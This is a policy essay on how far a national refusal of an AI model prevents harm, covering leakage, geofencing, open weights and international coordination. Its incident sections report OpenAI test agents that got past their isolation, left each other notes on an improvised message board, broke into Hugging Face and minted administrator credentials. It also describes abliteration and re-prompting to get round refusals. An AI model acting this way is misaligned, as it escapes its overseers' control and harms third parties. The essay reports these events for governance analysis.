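If an AI model's harms build up gradually among its users, a country that waits could learn from its neighbours in the same way. But thalidomide had been on sale for about four years before anyone publicly linked it to the birth defects, and a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. If the first serious harm is a large attack across borders, waiting wouldn't help much, because the country that waited could be the target.

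A country that refuses a product can also help other countries by serving as a comparison. Taussig noted that the children of American servicemen in Germany seemed unaffected, and that US army hospitals there didn't use thalidomide. H. Weicker, a German researcher, tried the same comparison on a larger scale by writing to American medical centres, and found an increase in limb defects only in Cincinnati. But he had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the low American numbers seemed to rule it out as the cause. A refusal can help to identify the cause of a harm only if researchers elsewhere know about the refusal and how much of the product is still getting through.

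Kelsey learned about the nerve damage by chance, from a journal that arrived weeks late, although the warning was already on British labels. An AI regulator that hopes to learn from other countries would do better to require developers to report serious incidents wherever they happen, as a condition of considering their applications.

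## Which AI harms does a national refusal keep out?

When an AI model would mainly hurt its users, refusing it protects a country much as refusing thalidomide protected the United States. A refusal achieves far less when the danger comes from someone using the model abroad or from the developer running it in-house.

### Harm from use at home

Bad medical advice mostly harms the person who asked for it. In an independent study, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions, failed to recommend emergency care in over half of the serious cases (OECD, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, 2026). A country that refused the tool would stop most of its residents from relying on it in an emergency.

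The benefit to Australians of refusing a model would depend on what they used instead. Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* estimates that about half of Australian adults use ChatGPT. If Australia refused it, some of them would ring a nurse, but others would ask a different chatbot that may be no better at spotting a heart attack. Healthdirect, the national health advice service, is offering its own AI assistant rather than discouraging people from using AI, and users can switch to a nurse at any point.

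Some harms to children are just as local. A companion chatbot that draws a lonely teenager into talk of self-harm hurts its own user, so a refusal removes most of the danger. But a stranger abroad can use an image model to fake a humiliating picture of a schoolgirl, and her country's refusal of that model won't stop the picture from reaching her classmates.

A refusal also prevents only some unlawful uses of personal data. A regulator that refuses a chatbot stops the developer from collecting what residents type into it. However, the developer may already have trained the model on web pages about those residents, and the refusal doesn't undo that. Users in other countries can still ask the model about these people.

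### Harm from elsewhere

A cyberattack can use an AI model without anyone in the victim's country using it. The attacker, the model and its server can all be abroad, as long as the target, such as a hospital or bank, can be reached over the internet. Refusing a model also would not repair old weaknesses in a government's own systems. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns Australian government agencies of a "vulnerability storm" because frontier AI makes such weaknesses more dangerous.

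If a model helped someone make a virus that caused a pandemic, infected travellers would carry it into every country, including those that had refused the model. Even a country with no AI users could suffer.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. This could start in the laboratory, before the developer has offered the model to anyone and so before a foreign regulator could refuse it.

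### How much harm a refusal prevents

A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. Let d be the share of the expected harm to a state's residents that comes from use inside the state. Let λ be leakage, as a share of that use. The refusal stops a share 1 − λ of the harm from inside and none of the harm from outside, so

share of harm prevented = d × (1 − λ)

For a consumer harm such as bad medical advice, the share of the harm that comes from use inside the country, d, might be 0.95. If a tenth of that use continues after the refusal, the refusal prevents 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent of the harm. For attacks on computer networks, most of which start abroad, d might be 0.05, and with the same leakage the refusal prevents 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured d for any frontier model, and how much use a real block stops is a separate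 question.

| Kind of harm | d | Prevented with no leakage | Prevented with 10% leakage | Prevented with 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm | 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 48% |
| Harm half from home, half from abroad | 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Cross-border attack | 0.05 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Better enforcement helps a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the last. A state that blocked every route to the model, using the surveillance this would require, would raise its protection against cross-border attacks only from 4.5 to 5 per cent.

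The imaginary model Heron shows how d could be low. Country A's residents would have sent 10 million of the 150 million requests Heron receives each day. If A's attackers made up the same proportion of the world's attackers, and all attackers chose targets without regard to borders, d for A would be about 0.067. With 10 per cent leakage, the refusal would prevent 6 per cent of the attacks on A. Australia has about a third of one per cent of the world's people, so its d would be lower still. But criminals do not choose targets at random, and a fraudster who knows the local banks and speaks the language may prefer victims at home, which would raise d.

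Leakage also has to be measured by harm, which can give a different result from measuring it by use. Suppose a tenth of Heron's users in A get round the block, but they include half of A's attackers, because attackers try harder than people who want help with an essay. For attacks, λ is then 0.5, even though the block stops nine in ten users.

The formula also assumes that the refusal does not change outside harm. This may overstate the benefit of refusing if defenders lose a useful tool. Cyber Daily reports that cyber-security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, regard AI as vital for defending networks as well as a help to attackers. But the Australian advisory says that government agencies can stay protected without the most advanced models, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics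 before buying into frontier AI*. These views are compatible because an agency that has neglected to install updates for years gains more from installing them than from buying a better model, while a well-run one may come to need the same tools as its attackers.

### Would a refusal have stopped the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

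If Australia had refused every OpenAI model at the start of the year, millions of Australians would have lost ChatGPT, but OpenAI's agent would still have reached the government portal. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models got into Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation", which the company could do without any Australian customers.

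Requiring approval before release would not have helped either, because a developer applies once it has a model to release. Australia could copy the American drug rules and demand evidence before testing begins, but only from laboratories in Australia, and OpenAI does most of its work in the United States.

A refusal might even have left Australia worse off after the incident, because it would have had less to threaten OpenAI with. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. OpenAI had a large Australian business to protect, and AI companies also like to build data centres in Australia because it has land and renewable energy.

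The government's response relies on that threat. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The standards would cover all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

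Australia would be using access to its market to influence what a company does in its own laboratories abroad, a use of the veto that the formula doesn't cover. It would lose that influence if it refused the company's models. The notification rule looks like the most practical part of the plan, since a company can comply without changing how it trains its models, and the rule addresses the months in which Australia knew nothing.

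### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The second, larger incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the tests ran on virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks got online through an internal service for installing software. They left notes for one another on an improvised message board and looked for the answers. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. The agents then used flaws Hugging Face did not know about to run commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control of several of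 its clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and getting online without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related fault on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. The developer had access to every log and still missed a danger that a foreign regulator would have had to spot from outside.

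A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller part, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In a separate test, another internal model, related to the then unreleased Astra, found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential for itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

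If France, say, had refused every OpenAI product, the intrusion would have happened in the same way. For an attack that starts inside a foreign developer's laboratory, d is zero. That summer, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the American government's request, but this restricted only outside users, and OpenAI's own testing continued.

Refusing release works poorly here because release is only a stand-in for what the regulator cares about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the AI law research institute LawAI, describes how rules fail when they rely on such stand-ins. One example is the 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it never counted as "in orbit". An AI law that applies only on release leaves a similar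 gap for a model that causes harm while used in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that whether the EU's AI Act has this gap is now an open question.

OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match these abilities soon. The company has an interest in presenting the incident as everyone's problem, but if its forecast is right, people anywhere could soon deliberately use such agents to attack Hugging Face. A refusal would then prevent only a few of the attacks, as in the bottom row of the table.

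### Who pays for a refusal?

When harm crosses borders, a country that refuses a dangerous model is the only one to lose the model's benefits, while other countries get most of the added safety. Each country therefore has a reason to leave refusal to others. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

In a hypothetical world of fifty equal-sized countries, Heron brings each country $10 billion a year in benefits. Its use in any one country also causes $0.5 billion of expected damage in every country, including the one where it is used, mostly through cyberattacks. If all fifty allow Heron, each gains $10 billion and suffers $25 billion of expected damage.

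If one country refuses alone and its refusal holds completely, it gives up $10 billion and avoids $0.5 billion of damage at home, leaving it $9.5 billion worse off. The other 49 countries avoid $24.5 billion of damage between them. In total, the refusal prevents $25 billion of damage at a cost of $10 billion. If all fifty refuse, each is $15 billion better off than if all had allowed the model.

The calculation changes if Heron also seriously harms its users. A country that expected this harm to add more than $9.5 billion of damage at home would refuse Heron out of self-interest, and its neighbours would benefit too.

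Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments overestimate what they would lose by regulating AI. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, the paper argues, a country gives up little by slowing down for safety, and racing leaves every country more exposed. This is a good answer to a government that fears losing its lead, but it is less help to one deciding whether to refuse a single foreign model, because when gaps close that quickly, other developers will soon offer something similar. The country would have to refuse those models as well, or accept that it had delayed the harm by only a few months.

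### Can one refusal persuade others?

A refusal can change what other governments do, which the fifty-country example leaves out. A regulator that refuses Heron and publishes its test results gives evidence to countries that couldn't afford to do the tests. It also shows them what a country loses by refusing, which they may have overestimated. When China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, other countries followed within days.

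But each extra refusal saves the first country $0.5 billion, so it has to persuade 19 others to refuse before it breaks even. Countries that would have refused anyway don't count, because the first country could have waited.

The Boeing case was also unusually easy, because every aviation authority knew about the two crashes. An AI regulator refusing a model before anything has gone wrong would have test results and an argument about what might happen, and a government that wants the model can find experts to dispute both. The United States may also oppose a refusal. Abiri describes the Trump administration pressing its allies to loosen their AI rules.

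Other countries also can't learn from a refusal they don't understand, as Weicker's mistake about thalidomide in America showed. If a country refused a model but kept the evidence confidential to protect the developer's trade secrets, other governments would learn very little.

### Refusing together

If several countries refuse at once, d for each of them covers use anywhere in the group. If countries that account for 60 per cent of Heron's use refuse it together, with 10 per cent leakage, each avoids about 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of the cross-border attacks, compared with 6 per cent when A refuses alone. The real figure would be lower, because some attackers would move to countries that still allow Heron or pay someone there to run it.

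Not every AI rule needs this kind of cooperation. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper published by LawAI, compares nine policy areas on criteria including how far harm crosses borders and how easily companies can exploit differences between countries' rules. It makes a strong case for international action on model evaluations and incident monitoring, and a weaker one on data privacy. This largely fits the division between local and cross-border harms, though data privacy covers both the chatbot's users and the people whose details it learned in training.

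Even a country that has joined a group refusal can gain by leaving it. In the fifty-country example, if one country allows Heron while the other 49 refuse it, that country gains $10 billion and suffers only the $0.5 billion of damage from its own use. To keep its members, the group has to make leaving cost more than the $9.5 billion difference.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and his co-authors, proposes a new international body that would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether each state's AI regulation met an agreed minimum. Participating states would ban imports of goods that depended on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. A developer that moved to a lax country would lose many customers, and the country would lose trade. The plan depends on enough large economies taking part to make exclusion a serious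 loss. Customs officials would also have to work out whether a foreign product was made with uncertified AI, which would be hard because so many businesses use AI.

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Prompt alerts would have helped Australia in June, although they would not have prevented the breach. The United States and China, the two main home states, did not sign.

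Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be quick compared with the four years European maritime authorities took after the Amoco Cadiz spill to agree on joint inspections of foreign ships.

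## How well does a block hold when the model is served from abroad?

When a market state refuses a hosted model, the developer and its servers are usually abroad. The state can still restrict its residents' access by ordering internet providers to block the service, pressing app stores to remove the app, or getting the developer to geofence the country.

### What each kind of block stops

Internet providers can block their customers from reaching a website without the developer's help. This stops people who give up when the page doesn't load, but not those who connect through another country using a virtual private network (VPN), which many companies use for ordinary security. A network block also misses models inside other products. If an airline's help desk sends passengers' questions to Heron from a server in Ireland, an internet provider in country B sees only a connection to the airline.

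Even a network block that people can bypass can reduce use a great deal. In 2017 Ukraine ordered its internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network. The political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko found in 2022 that Ukrainians' activity on the site fell, although most of them could legally and technically bypass the block. Users with close ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as anyone else. The block was probably more effective because Ukrainians could easily switch to Facebook.

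App stores can withdraw an app in one country and keep it available elsewhere. That stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones generally keep working, and so does the website.

A developer that geofences its model checks where each user seems to be. To open an account for early versions of ChatGPT, for example, people needed an IP address and a phone number in a permitted country. Only the developer can cut off business customers who use the model through its API, and only it has the logs that might show who has evaded the block. But it has less reason than the state to search them carefully, because some of the people evading the block are paying customers.

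### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Italians lost ChatGPT almost overnight while people in neighbouring countries kept it, which gave economists a natural experiment.

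Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every change, so the economists could see who was working each day. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it, then measured how much the change in Italy differed from the change in the other three countries.

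Across all the Italian users, the ban made no measurable difference to output. On an average day about 23 per cent of users recorded some work, and the estimated effect of the ban was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Users with newer accounts were about 10 per cent more likely to record some work in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The economists suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems, a more routine kind of work.

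The first version of this study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect. Among about 8,000 users, the chance of releasing new software halved for two working days and then recovered. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or another organisation. But releases are rare (about 2.4 per cent of these users made one on a given day), and the larger study has since replaced this version. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates that developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent just after the same ban began.

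These estimates differ too widely to show how much Italian programmers relied on ChatGPT, and they are even weaker evidence of how many kept using it. If output didn't change, everyone may have bypassed the ban, or ChatGPT may never have made much difference. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology but wasn't banned.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's data on circumvention tools are more direct. They used other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Google's index of these searches was 52.2 points above that estimate. The gap averaged 20.6 points over the week and had mostly closed by the end. The number of people in Italy using bridges, the unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9 per cent.

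The index measures relative interest, so 52 points doesn't mean that half of Italy's ChatGPT users looked for a VPN. People stop searching when they find a way in, but also when they give up. The data show that some Italians tried to get round the ban within days, but not how many succeeded.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making several changes. It published a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, gave Europeans a form to object, and asked users in Italy to confirm their age. It also let people ask it to delete false information about them, though it said it couldn't yet correct such errors. Leakage hardly weakened the Garante's position, because the Garante wanted OpenAI to handle data differently and OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back.

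### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has blocked ChatGPT in China, Russia and Iran for much longer, and China also restricts it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for signs that scientists in such countries were using it anyway.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Researchers took thousands of scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT came out, had it polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

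By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of abstracts from China and 11 per cent of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. In the nearly ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no real competitors, the flagged share did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. The gap opened before the first major Chinese chatbot became available to the general public at the end of August 2023, so Chinese models are unlikely to explain it.

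The method has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The classifier flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, so some of the later detections must be false too. The researchers also wrote the polishing instructions, and scientists may have used different ones. The method misses scientists who used ChatGPT to write code but not abstracts. After the first few months, some authors may have been using another company's chatbot.

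It is also hard to know how much scientists in China would have used ChatGPT if it had been freely available, because they have more to gain from help with English than scientists in Britain do. The researchers therefore compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. But more than 80 per cent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the comparison is mostly between China and a few of its neighbours.

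If 40 per cent of Chinese abstracts would have carried traces of ChatGPT without the restrictions, leakage would be 22/40, or 55 per cent. So even if the restrictions prevented a lot of use, more than half of the use that would have happened without them probably continued. Scientists may be unusual, though, since publishing in English matters to their careers and they may be better than most people at getting around the restrictions.

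### Three actions against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that EU data law did not apply to it. It also said it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

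On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the app had already gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and people with accounts could still log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on a cyberattack. OpenAI had switched off its service in Italy after a similar order. If DeepSeek did not do the same, Italy would have to get its internet providers to block the website, which would not affect DeepSeek's published weights.

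South Korea suspended only new downloads of the DeepSeek app, starting on 15 February 2025. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The privacy regulator advised people who already had the app not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

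Yet this narrow block got results. In March the regulator's chairman said DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with the law, Asia Business Daily reported. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent what users typed to a Beijing company, a practice it stopped on 10 April, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. On 28 April DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy, with a Korean version, accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, and reopened downloads, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

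The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these and had no office in the EU, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law required both companies to review the report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this turns app stores into judges of complicated disputes about data protection. Whether a regulator's refusal takes effect also depends on two American companies that may disagree with it.

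The regulators in South Korea and, in 2023, Italy got concessions without stopping all use, because the developers wanted to be in those countries. A state that refused Heron to keep it away from hackers would gain nothing from a block like South Korea's, because hackers could still use the website.

### Keeping China out

Some American developers want to keep out users in a particular country, and their experience shows how well geofencing works when the developer tries to enforce it. OpenAI stepped up its blocking in July 2024 after it kept detecting API traffic from China, according to Bao and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China either, citing national security.

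In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that companies from restricted countries "continue accessing our services", for example through subsidiaries elsewhere (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It therefore barred any company with majority owners in those countries, wherever the company operated. The change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). That figure gives a rough idea of how much such companies had been spending.

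Five months later Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Unauthorized use continued under the tighter rules. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including Ant, an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, had been using Claude's coding tool without permission, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

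*Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude account bans"; 袁, 2026) reports more figures, which Anthropic gave when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Between 5 and 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. The company also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Users appealed against 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, so its checks also shut out some people who had done nothing wrong.

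The revenue figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure use from China. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Nobody knows how much people in China would use Claude if they were allowed to, so we can't calculate leakage. But large companies were still getting in, although Anthropic had the logs and a strong motive to enforce the block.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules have tied Claude access to both location and ownership, and the company can check users' identities. Some users in China said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

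### Who stops and who carries on

Blocks work best on people who have no strong preference between models. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper cites a field experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave internet users in China free tools for getting round censorship. Access alone didn't make people want more uncensored news. So a student who wants help with an essay will probably just use an approved chatbot. Bao and colleagues mention similar findings on digital piracy, where bans may put off casual users without stopping committed ones.

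Businesses also tend to comply when their own government blocks a model. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which may be why their first study found a fall in releases only among users with an employer or other organisation. Ant and ByteDance got round an American supplier's rules, but a company has more to fear from the state where it keeps its staff and bank accounts.

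A state has the most control over its own offices. The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) notes that Taiwan and Australia were also acting against DeepSeek by June 2025. Both had told government bodies to keep it off their systems. A government that owns the computers and employs the people using them can enforce such a rule without help from the developer or an internet provider.

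Blocks work worst on people who badly want a particular model, such as AI companies that want to learn from a rival's model and criminals who need something the approved models won't do.

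## What is left of a refusal once the weights are published?

OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off in Italy because the model ran on its own servers. If it had published the weights, Italians could have kept using their copies even after the company obeyed the Garante. A developer can move back from abroad or stop serving a country from foreign servers, but it cannot take back published weights.

### What the developer gives up

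A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards when someone gets past them, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these abilities once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute.

Model weights are large files, but they are easy to move. The Chinese company Tencent released Hy3 in July 2026. The full version takes up 598 gigabytes and a compressed version takes up 300 (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). The full version downloads in about 80 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, and anyone who has it can then copy it to a disk and pass it on without using the internet.

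Anyone with the weights can also change the model, and can often easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. One method, abliteration, finds and removes the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. Attackers may not need to do this. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the ten tasks it was given that involved building working attacks on software, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

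Size limits who can run the strongest open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, so most people would have to rent servers. But renting is cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

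### What a state can still reach

A state can order Hugging Face to remove the weights or block downloads from its territory. This would stop many casual users. But Tencent released Hy3 on ModelScope, a Chinese repository, on the same day as on Hugging Face, and a French order to Hugging Face would not bind ModelScope.

Companies that run open models for paying customers are easier for regulators to reach. A large cloud provider has local customers, and often local data centres, which it won't put at risk for the sake of one model among hundreds. Banks and hospitals have auditors who would ask which model they were using. Public bodies have to follow government instructions, such as the Taiwanese and Australian rules on DeepSeek.

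The state has almost no control over someone who runs a copy on a private machine. The user sends no requests to a foreign AI company that an internet provider could detect, and the developer has no logs. Unless it searched computers, an authority would learn about this use only if someone talked about it or investigators found the model after a crime. The state has even less control over an attacker who runs the weights abroad.

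### DeepSeek's model on other companies' servers

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone use, change and sell it. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Amazon did the same on 30 January. In February the American search company Perplexity published its own version, R1 1776, retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress.

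Other companies have hosted DeepSeek's later models in the same way. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of models listed DeepSeek-V3.2 both on DeepSeek's own service and on the servers of Fireworks, an American company. CAISI, a US government agency, downloaded DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so it could test the model without sending DeepSeek any questions.

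Whether this was leakage depends on what Italy was trying to stop. The Garante was worried about what DeepSeek did with personal data. An Italian firm that ran R1 on a server in Frankfurt sent nothing to China, so it did not undermine the Garante's aim, although the weights still contained any personal details the model had learned in training. If Italy had refused R1 because it was too good at hacking, the copies on Microsoft's and Amazon's servers would have been leakage, and blocking DeepSeek's website would have done very little to stop it.

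A regulator's tests are also less informative when other companies host the model. CAISI warns that the same models may perform differently on those companies' services, especially in tests of security and safeguards. For example, only some hosts may add a filter that blocks requests for malware.

### Licences that leave out whole regions

Some developers publish weights but refuse to license them in certain places. The licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, which Tencent released in September 2025, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent's earlier licences for video and 3D models contain the same exclusion.

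Meta's 2024 policy for Llama 3.2 is narrower. It denies people who live in the EU and companies based there the rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that others have built on these models. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025.

Data protection law probably explains much of Meta's caution. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK, the highest rates of the four. The researchers attribute most of the four companies' delays to regulation, mainly of training on personal data, though they had to infer motives from public sources. They found that images, audio and video met greater barriers than text. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had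 caused any delays, but its enforcement had not begun when their data ended.

These clauses do little to change who can get the weights. Unless the repository checks where people are, someone in Paris can download them as easily as someone in Singapore. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page links straight to the weights of a model under Tencent's community licence. Meta asks people for their country before they can download Llama from its own Hugging Face pages, but anyone who passes the check can post a copy elsewhere without one.

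The clauses do affect people who want to stay within the law. In *Hunyuan License?*, a question on a forum for users of image and video software, Arunderan asked from the EU whether it was even permissible to put videos made with Tencent's model on YouTube. A company with a legal department would probably choose another model. A fraudster has no reason to obey the clauses, so a regulator worried about crime gains almost nothing from the exclusion. The developer may gain more, since under the European Commission's guidelines a clear exclusion can shift the developer's duties to whoever builds the model into a product for the EU.

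The developer can also drop the exclusion at any time. Tencent's preview of Hy3 in April 2026 had regional limits, but the company removed them in July when it released the full version under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. European users thanked the company on its Hugging Face page, and Tencent now offers Hy3 through a partner in South Korea, one of the countries its older licences exclude.

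### How far behind are the open models?

Even if a state refuses a model and the developer keeps the weights private, the refusal can lose its effect when someone else publishes an equally good model. Estimates of how long this takes range from about three to eight months.

For GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, the estimated lag behind closed models depends on what is tested. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it at 3.4 months on a general index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, while its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI also estimated a four-month lag on 70 short hacking tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on a long simulated attack, where a model has to plan and keep going through many steps.

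Epoch AI's general estimate is that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of simulated resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

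CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has an even chance.

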